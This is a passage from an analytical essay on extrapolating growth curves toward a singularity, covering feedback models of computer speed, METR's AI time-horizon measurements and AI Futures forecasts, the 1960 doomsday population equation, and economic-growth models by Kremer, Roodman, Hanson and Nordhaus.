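Long before the singularity, the curves for computer speed with and without machine help are almost the same. If people alone would double computer speed every 18 months, the curve with machine help is only about 5% higher six and a half years before the singularity. A forecaster with perfect data up to that point could still mistake one curve for the other.

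Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. V = e^√W still produced a singularity, but V = W produced only exponential growth. V = W² also produced a singularity. This equation would hold if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Its solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

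Moravec found the cases between V = W and V = W² hard to analyse. But if computers do all the research and V is a power of W, then W′ = V is the general growth equation again, so W becomes infinite in finite time for any power above 1.

Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve lies just on the finite side of this boundary. In Sandberg's account, Kurzweil first assumed that the pace of technology is proportional to knowledge, which makes knowledge grow exponentially. He then added resources for computation, N, which themselves grow exponentially with time:

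W′ = kNW, where N = e^(ct), with the solution W = exp((k/c)(e^(ct) − 1))

for a quantity that starts at 1. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but it rises with the calendar and not with the stock of knowledge, so W is finite at every date.

Sandberg objected that resources should grow with knowledge too, since knowledge makes the economy richer, and that any such feedback would produce a finite-time singularity. His first point is convincing, but the second is slightly too strong. Knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if resources grow with even a small power of it, but its growth remains doubly exponential if they grow with its logarithm. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil argued for the logarithm on the grounds that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but is worth only a little more to each of them, so its total value grows as n log n rather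 than n². This is a plausible description of a network's value, but it doesn't establish how fast a network of machines would do research.

| Model | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R | infinite at a finite date |
| Moravec, people only | W′ = 1, V = e^W | exponential growth of speed |
| Moravec, people and computers | W′ = 1 + V, V = e^W | infinite at a finite date |
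| Moravec, weaker link | W′ = 1 + V, V = W | exponential |
| Moravec, speed and number both grow | W′ = 1 + V, V = W² | infinite at a finite date |
| Kurzweil | W′ = kNW, N exponential in time | doubly exponential |

None of the three men had data over time on how much machines contributed to research. They chose the feedback on general grounds, and whether their projections produced a singularity depended on that choice.

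### How METR measures time horizons

Since 2025 many forecasters have based their projections on the time horizon, a direct measure of what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures it as the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI system takes.

METR's suite consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

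ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t.

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, or 2^(a/b) minutes. The logistic curve relates p to task length, so it gives no evidence about whether horizons will follow an S-curve over the years.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it does not have an even chance on every task near its horizon. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that the professionals who do them lack the background knowledge of a regular employee. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague.

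Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether equal steps on this scale mean equal gains in ability. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, letting a task's difficulty for AI depend more flexibly on its length. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A system whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

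Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth of horizons, and when they plotted estimated ability directly, it followed METR's trend closely. Their work is more troubling for long-range projection, because nothing guarantees that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those in the suite. If the rise flattened again, horizons would jump while ability improved at its usual pace, and if it steepened, horizons would stall. A sudden acceleration on METR's chart is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

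### Extending the horizon

METR's March 2025 paper reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. With the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time depended heavily on which years were included. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings. It also shows when the horizon would reach a working month if it was 16 hours in May 2026.

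| Data used | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | July 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | March 2028 |

The recent window describes current development methods, but it contains fewer systems and covers less time. The long window averages over different periods. The choice of window affects the projection, because the differences between the windows show that growth sped up. The trend may have moved once to a faster exponential, or its doubling time may still be shrinking.

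If doubling times keep shrinking, the curve can become infinite. Suppose that the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

With a constant doubling time of 4 months, the horizon would double only ten times in those 40 months, growing about a thousandfold from 16 hours to roughly eight working years. Yet the accelerating curve reaches a working month after 12 months, and the constant-doubling curve after 13.5. That six-week difference would be the main sign of which curve is right, and measurement errors could easily hide it.

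The projected date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. With a first doubling of 4 months, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 20 months if each took 20% less. The starting horizon has no effect. With the same first doubling and a shrinkage of 10%, a horizon of one second would become infinite on the same date as a horizon of 16 hours. A forecast based on such a curve can therefore give an early date almost regardless of how capable present systems are. In the general growth equation, the 10% shrinkage corresponds to an exponent of 1.15, only slightly above the exponent of 1 that gives exponential growth, and historical data would have to be precise enough to measure that small difference.

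An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. It would mean that a system has at least an even chance of succeeding at tasks of any length, which might be possible for a system of finite ability if it could notice and correct its mistakes as it worked. However, METR found that for systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the curve that would lead to an infinite horizon, but this comparison ended before most of the faster growth.

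In May 2026 the measurements reached the limit of the task suite. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice warning that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". This makes the series least dependable at the point from which forecasters extend it. METR could not tell a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, a difference of a whole doubling.

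### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for the 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so according to this fit, growth had already begun to slow. The typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

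Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 4 minutes is as large as GPT-4's whole horizon but only 3% of GPT-5's. Fitting in minutes therefore gives nearly all the weight to the newest systems, so the long exponential rise before them has little effect on the curve.

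METR had rejected logistic fits because it saw no sign of a slowdown. It argued that when only the left side of an S-curve is visible, tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Later measurements count against this particular curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which the fit placed two months before GPT-5 appeared. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing near that value would have a ceiling under five hours. METR's measurements reached 16 hours less than a year after the fitted inflection.

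Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model that has not failed in this way. It treats ability as the product of a language model's basic capability and a reasoning factor, which developers began to train systematically with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve. In their fit, basic capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The product of two staggered S-curves can look exponential for years, because the later factor drives growth once the earlier one slows. It then levels off unless a further breakthrough adds another factor.

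This model agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and falls below it afterwards. METR's old suite reached its limit before the two diverged, so it could not decide between them. Ge and colleagues offered the model as a plausible alternative, not a refutation of METR, and it has more adjustable parameters than the exponential. The model is useful mainly because it explains how one new technique could have caused the speed-up since 2024 without any help from AI in research.

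### The AI Futures forecasts

In April 2025, the group now called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's later AI Futures Model projects when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated the time horizon such a system would need, used METR's series to convert that horizon into effective compute (the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms), and projected when developers would reach that amount.

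In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised the inputs in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, the lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so his new judgement of what the target requires had an effect on the same scale as the new measurements.

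Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how much the doubling time would shrink as effective compute grows, and different assumptions about this could produce vastly different dates. Both problems are serious because more data on present systems would not settle them.

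In August the group therefore adopted coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, as its preferred measure. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. This measure is closer to the feedback that matters because it concerns the people who build AI systems. But the method still needs a threshold that nobody has observed, and faster coding may not speed up research by the same factor.

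### Evidence on the strength of feedback

Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, to try to measure AI's effect on research as a whole, and it published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. Human researchers still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

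METR estimated overall that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was uncertain. It also noted that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either could exaggerate the acceleration.

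The result also depends on which systems are included. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot check those data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

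In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since the answers took little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If researchers were 12 times as productive and AI had raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7, the strength of feedback λ would be only about 0.2. In Solomonoff's example, the infinity would then come after 36 years instead of 11. If the employees overestimated their gains, λ could be considerably higher.

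A singularity depends on whether AI adds research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to find, which is the comparison between λ and β. A present speed-up, however large, cannot show whether it will. The most directly relevant finding is that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. However, METR said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

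The forecasters at AI Futures responded by moving their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November all the authors expected one during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

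This is a large revision for one estimate with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one graph when the companies had already described similar acceleration. His criticism is fair insofar as the report confirmed earlier claims, but an outside investigation is better evidence than a company's description of itself, even with much of the evidence removed.

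Data from everyday work at OpenAI suggest slower progress. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks use tidy tasks with clear success criteria and so exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, and employees may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hold the measured length down. But Naam's data concern actual research, and forecasts of self-improving AI depend on that research speeding up.

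METR extended its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the AI systems were weaker at judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

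Developers can train AI on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a program can check each answer. Judgement about which research directions to pursue is much harder to train, because the value of a new direction may take months to become clear. If this judgement continues to improve more slowly than coding, people will remain a bottleneck in the research, and increases in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete will speed it up less and less.

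## Extrapolating world population and economic output

In Solomonoff's model, better computers enlarge the research community, and a larger community improves computers faster. Something similar may have happened among people for thousands of years, as a growing population made more inventions and those inventions made it possible to feed more people. Several authors have looked for this loop in estimates of world population and economic output, and the curves they fitted become infinite in the 21st century.

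### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists often assume that the members of a growing population compete for food and space, so growth slows as numbers rise and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people may be an exception because they communicate. They can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be more effective. The paper therefore lets the percentage growth rate rise with the population, N:

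N′ = aN^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N = C/(t₀ − t)^k.

Here a, k and C are constants and t₀ is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Since k is close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola with an exponent of 2. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining until t₀. The estimates typically lay within 7% of the curve.

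The fraction 0.87 of a year corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says the exact day was a joke. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the formula gave a range from 2021 to 2032. That margin covers the uncertainty in fitting the curve to the old population estimates, but not the chance that population would stop following the curve.

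The paper also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population history up to their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This is a reasonable check that the date did not depend only on the last few data points, but it assumes that someone in Charlemagne's day would have chosen the same formula.

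The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people. The last column gives the annual growth rate the formula requires, 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

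For over thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast, titled a 1987 update *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind shortly afterwards, according to UN figures.

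The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. It peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had dropped below 1% by 2020, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026). In the 1960s population was growing faster than the formula required, and the resulting lead took about two decades to disappear. Comparing only the totals in 1987 would have made the forecast look successful, although the growth rate had been falling for more than twenty years while the formula required it to rise.

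Growth slowed because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and people then start to have fewer children. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", Cohen told Gibbs. That is true of the equation, but the paper ends with a recommendation to halve the birth rate and keep the average family to just over two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula failed partly because people did roughly what the paper recommended. On the predicted date, the world had over 8 billion people.

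### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper hardly explained how a larger population improves its own living conditions. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His mechanism relies on technology being nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until output per person is just enough to live on.

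In Sandberg's notation, L is population, A is the level of technology and Y is output. Y₀ and B are constants, and α lies between 0 and 1:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

A′ = BLA.

The exponent 1 − α is below 1, so doubling the number of workers does not double the output. Limited land is the usual reason. The hyperbola follows in four steps:

1. If output per person stays at the subsistence level ȳ, then Y = ȳL, and the first equation becomes ȳL = Y₀(AL)^(1−α).
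2. Solving for L gives L = cA^((1−α)/α), where c is a constant. The level of technology thus determines how many people can live.
3. Population therefore grows (1−α)/α times as fast as technology in percentage terms.
4. By the second equation, technology grows at the rate BL, so L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L².

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, which is within about 1% of the exponent in the 1960 paper. The hyperbola depends on both of Kremer's assumptions. If population stayed constant, the second equation would give only exponential growth of technology. The Malthusian assumption stopped holding once families used higher incomes to live better and had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced a proportionally larger population.

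Kremer's model predicts that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. He tested this on estimates going back to one million BC and found that it held over most of history. The economist Bradford De Long summarised Kremer's population figures in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, and they imply these average growth rates:

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
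| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.00035% |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.028% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.044% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.094% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1950 | 1.2 billion | 0.73% |

From the first row to the last, population grows about 10,000-fold and its growth rate about 2,000-fold. Larger populations clearly tended to grow faster, but the growth rate was only roughly proportional to population. In the first millennium AD, population grew well under half as fast as in the millennium before, although it had more than tripled. Growth did not return to its earlier rate until after 1500.

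Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World off from the Americas and Australia off from Tasmania. He found that the societies with larger initial populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't rely on fitting a curve to a few ancient totals. But only a handful of such societies existed, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals they could farm.

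A related model by the historian Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues, which Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, describes, makes population follow a logistic curve whose ceiling is proportional to technology, T:

N′ = a(bT − N)N

T′ = cNT.

While population stays close to the ceiling bT, it grows at nearly the same percentage rate as technology, cN, so its curve is again close to a hyperbola. The model explains over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from the steep rise of the last two or three centuries, and many curves that rise sharply at the end would explain most of it.

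### Oscillations and random shocks

By the time Johansen and Sornette published their projection in 2001, population growth had been slowing for three decades. They extended a power law with oscillations through data on population, economic output and financial markets, and obtained a date of 2052, give or take 10 years. In a general form, the curve is

X = A + (t₀ − t)^(−m)[B + C cos(ω ln(t₀ − t) + ψ)].

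Without the cosine, this is an ordinary curve with a finite-time singularity at t₀. The cosine makes growth alternate between faster and slower than this curve. The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining before t₀, so each swing is shorter than the last by a constant factor. If that factor is 2 and one peak comes 800 years before t₀, the next ones come 400, 200 and 100 years before it.

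The oscillations can help locate the date, since the shrinking intervals between them converge on t₀. They also add constants to the fit, and a flexible curve fitted to sparse data can show spurious patterns. One possible reason for such swings, discussed by Heylighen, is that each major innovation has to spread through society before the next can take hold. He doubts that the intervals would be regular, since many innovations spread at once and some are much harder to adopt than others. For instance, mobile phones spread faster than the web in most countries because they were cheaper and easier to use.

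Johansen and Sornette placed the peak in population growth in 1970 and regarded it as a rounding-off of the singularity. A real population has to leave the curve before the singularity, and the roughly 80 years between 1970 and 2052 are only about 4% of the two millennia they studied. This interpretation is consistent with their view of a singularity as a change of regime, but it makes the date hard to test, because both rising and falling growth before 2052 can count as signs that the change is near.

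In 2020, Roodman modeled economic growth as a process that includes random shocks. In an ordinary hyperbolic fit, a plague or a war is a temporary deviation, and the next data point should return to the curve. In Roodman's stochastic model, the economy continues from wherever the shock left it, so the model yields a probability distribution over future paths, each with its own date at which output becomes infinite. When fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model implied that an explosion was almost certain, with a median date of 2047. Most past observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model would have predicted from the previous observation.

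Roodman concluded that the human economy is unstable and that its growth could also end in collapse. His model depends on the acceleration resuming, however, and recent growth gives little sign of it. An archived blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, based on De Long's estimates:

| Doubling completed in | Years it took |
|---|---|
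| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Up to 1975, each doubling of world economic output took on average about 55% as long as the one before. The doubling after 1995 took more than 20 years. Had the earlier trend continued, the doublings after 1975 would have taken 8.2, 4.5, 2.5 years and so on, for a total of 18 years, and output would have become infinite around 1993.

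Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and he thinks we cannot be sure whether the current one is different. This is a fair reason not to declare the acceleration over. But the current slowdown is in the best-measured part of the series, while the evidence for most earlier ones is poor. In addition, shocks in Roodman's model only postpone the explosion. The model cannot represent a lasting change such as the demographic transition, in which the link between output and population growth disappears.

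### Growth as a series of exponential modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, described the same kind of data with three successive exponential modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) instead of a hyperbola. Hanson (2000) estimated that output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. This combination fitted the data better than a hyperbola did, but some improvement was to be expected because it has more constants to adjust, including a growth rate and a starting level for each mode.

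Modes can overlap. For two modes that produce X₁ and X₂, one of Hanson's models combines them as

X = (X₁^p + X₂^p)^(1/p).

The constant p determines how abruptly the faster mode takes over. If p is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. If p is close to 0, the modes complement each other and the growth rate rises gradually from that of the slower mode to that of the faster one. Hanson found that farming had substituted for hunting, whereas industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution the smoother transition.

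His estimated doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year, but world output has never grown that fast. The fastest doubling in the list above took 15 years. The gradual transition explains the difference. In the fitted model, output doubles every 6.3 years only once the industrial mode has fully taken over.

Hanson assumed that the transition to the next growth mode would resemble the past ones. The farming mode grew 246 times as fast as the hunting mode, and the industrial mode 144 times as fast as the farming mode. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 9 to 16 days for the next mode.

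Hanson found that each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, which can be used to estimate when the next mode will begin. If the factor is 200 to 500, a mode lasts for 7.6 to 9 doublings. World output doubled about five times between 1900 and 2020, so if the current mode is counted from 1900, between 2.6 and 4 doublings remained. At 20 years per doubling, the next mode would begin between about 2070 and 2100. At Hanson's 6.3 years per doubling, it would begin between 2037 and 2045. Counting from the start of the Industrial Revolution gives an even earlier date.

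In his abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. In a stronger passage of the paper, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that anyone who takes the model seriously and expects new transitions to resemble old ones will find it hard to escape the conclusion that growth could change dramatically within that time. His early estimates were unsettled. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to an email list, he gave the present doubling time as 15 years and expected a transition within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. By the time he revised the paper, he expected the new mode's doubling time to be days.

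Cold Takes describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to explore whether a faster growth mode could follow the present one. Half a century without acceleration counts against the hyperbola but not against Hanson's approach, which predicts steady growth between transitions. But the approach relies on only two transitions, and its equations do not produce a third. The growth data also do not show what would cause a new mode.

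### Guesswork in the early data

The longest series depend on very old and uncertain estimates. For population before 10,000 BC, Kremer and De Long used three figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson complained that the figures had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that Deevey gave no sources for them, and he replaced them with more recent ones. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that the choice of figures did not seem to affect its overall conclusions.

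The output data depend partly on the population data. Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so De Long combined population estimates with crude estimates of output per person. According to Hanson, De Long filled the long gap in the middle of his series using a linear relationship observed between roughly 1850 and 1950. For most of history, a curve fitted to world output is therefore largely a curve fitted to population, so agreement between the output and population curves adds little support for acceleration.

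Even the population of the Roman era is uncertain enough to affect the extrapolation. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, whereas Kremer used a figure of 170 million. A higher starting point means slower growth over the following centuries and changes how steeply the curve must bend later. De Long warned that the estimates were not necessarily correct just because his sources agreed with other authorities.

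Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the fullest case against the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the population figures for most of the period before 1500 are close to guesses, so they cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He also found no clear support for steady acceleration in archaeologists' estimates of population change, which are based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from different times. A long period of slow, irregular growth followed by one great jump would fit the reliable evidence about as well as steady acceleration does.

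Growth of both population and output was far higher in the twentieth century than at any time before 1700, and no plausible revision of the ancient data would change that. Garfinkel's objection therefore does not cast doubt on the jump in growth, but it is a serious problem for anyone who needs the exact shape of the curve. A hyperbola and a single jump imply very different futures, and a past jump does not provide a date for the next one.

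### If people are no longer the input

Heylighen accepted that hyperbolic population growth was over but argued that the feedback behind it had changed form. When life becomes less risky, parents have fewer children and invest more in each of them. People become healthier, better educated and more able to innovate, so growth may have shifted from population to what he calls human potential. Technology could then keep growing hyperbolically even as population levels off.

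Sandberg describes a growth model that shows what this would require. Capital, such as machines and laboratories, enters both production and research. If the research input from people stays constant, the growth of technology depends on capital, K, and on existing technology, A:

A′ = bK^β × A^θ.

People save a fixed share of output, which adds to capital. In the long run, capital and technology can grow in step, so that A′ is proportional to A^(β+θ). A finite-time singularity is then possible with a constant population if β + θ exceeds 1. With β = 0.3, the model reaches a singularity when θ = 0.8 but not when θ = 0.5. Machines that do research would raise β, restoring the feedback that population growth used to supply.

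This makes Heylighen's reply coherent but doesn't confirm it. He acknowledged that human potential is difficult to quantify and suggested looking for the hyperbola in measures of productivity. World output has doubled more slowly since 1975, which is so far evidence against the hyperbola. His estimate of the date, around 2040, is also less solid than it appears, because it summarises other authors' projections of different events, including the doomsday date published in 1960 and Kurzweil's 2045.

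In 1979 the political scientist Rein Taagepera showed that hyperbolic growth could end in several ways. His model, which Sandberg summarises, adds nonrenewable resources to population and technology. Growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run short, population levels off and probably declines. If recycling stabilises the use of resources early enough, hyperbolic growth continues for longer. If population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential.

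### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked in recent economic data for signs of an approaching singularity, by which he meant a sharp acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and artificial intelligence. He thought the main question was how easily computing can substitute for other things.

In production, a simple version of the argument combines labour, L, with capital, K, whose efficiency, E, rises as computers improve:

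Y = [(EK)^ρ + L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If ρ is between 0 and 1, capital can replace labour easily. As E rises, capital produces a larger part of output, and labour eventually stops limiting growth. Output is then close to EK. If people invest a fixed share, s, of it, capital grows at the rate sE, which rises as computers improve. If they improve exponentially, growth is doubly exponential, so Nordhaus's kind of singularity doesn't require any quantity to become infinite at a finite date. If ρ is negative, labour continues to limit growth. A hospital with unlimited computing power still needs nurses, and the economy grows only as fast as the inputs that computers cannot replace.

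The same issue arises in consumption. When computing becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises, and its rapid improvement then has a growing effect on the whole economy. If its share falls, sectors that improve slowly, such as health care and education, increasingly determine overall growth.

These mechanisms should produce signs before growth explodes. Nordhaus checked, mainly in data for the United States, whether productivity growth was rising, capital was receiving a larger share of income, capital was growing faster relative to output, and information technology was gaining in importance. Most of these signs were absent. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and capital's share of income had risen too slowly to suggest a singularity within the next few decades. Kendiukhov (2020) observes in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model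 With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that the results tend to show that a singularity is not near, although the tests do not distinguish a finite-time singularity from growth that accelerates but never becomes infinite.

Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2021 in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The tests are more useful than another fit to ancient population figures because Nordhaus used well-measured data and looked for the mechanism that would cause the acceleration. But they can detect a singularity only once its effects have reached the national accounts. An acceleration that began inside a few AI companies would not appear there until those companies' products had changed production elsewhere. Nordhaus's data also end before the rapid spread of generative AI in the 2020s.

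## Fitting logistic curves to counts of innovations

Forecasters who fit hyperbolas to population and output assume that invention drives both. Others count the inventions themselves and have often fitted S-curves to the counts, so they expect a slowdown, and some think it began long ago.

The forecaster first chooses a list of innovations, such as a chronology of science or a patent register, and decides whether to divide the yearly counts by population. The forecaster then adds up the counts and fits a logistic curve to the running total by estimating a growth rate, an inflection point and a ceiling, K. Dividing the present total by K gives the share of the ceiling reached so far. The forecaster can also fit the yearly counts directly, because they form a bell curve when the total follows an S-curve. The area under the bell curve equals K.

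The results depend mainly on K, and a forecaster who doubles the ceiling also moves the inflection point later.

### How much of the curve the data must cover

If t_m is the date of the inflection point, the logistic curve is

X = K/(1 + e^(−rK(t − t_m))).

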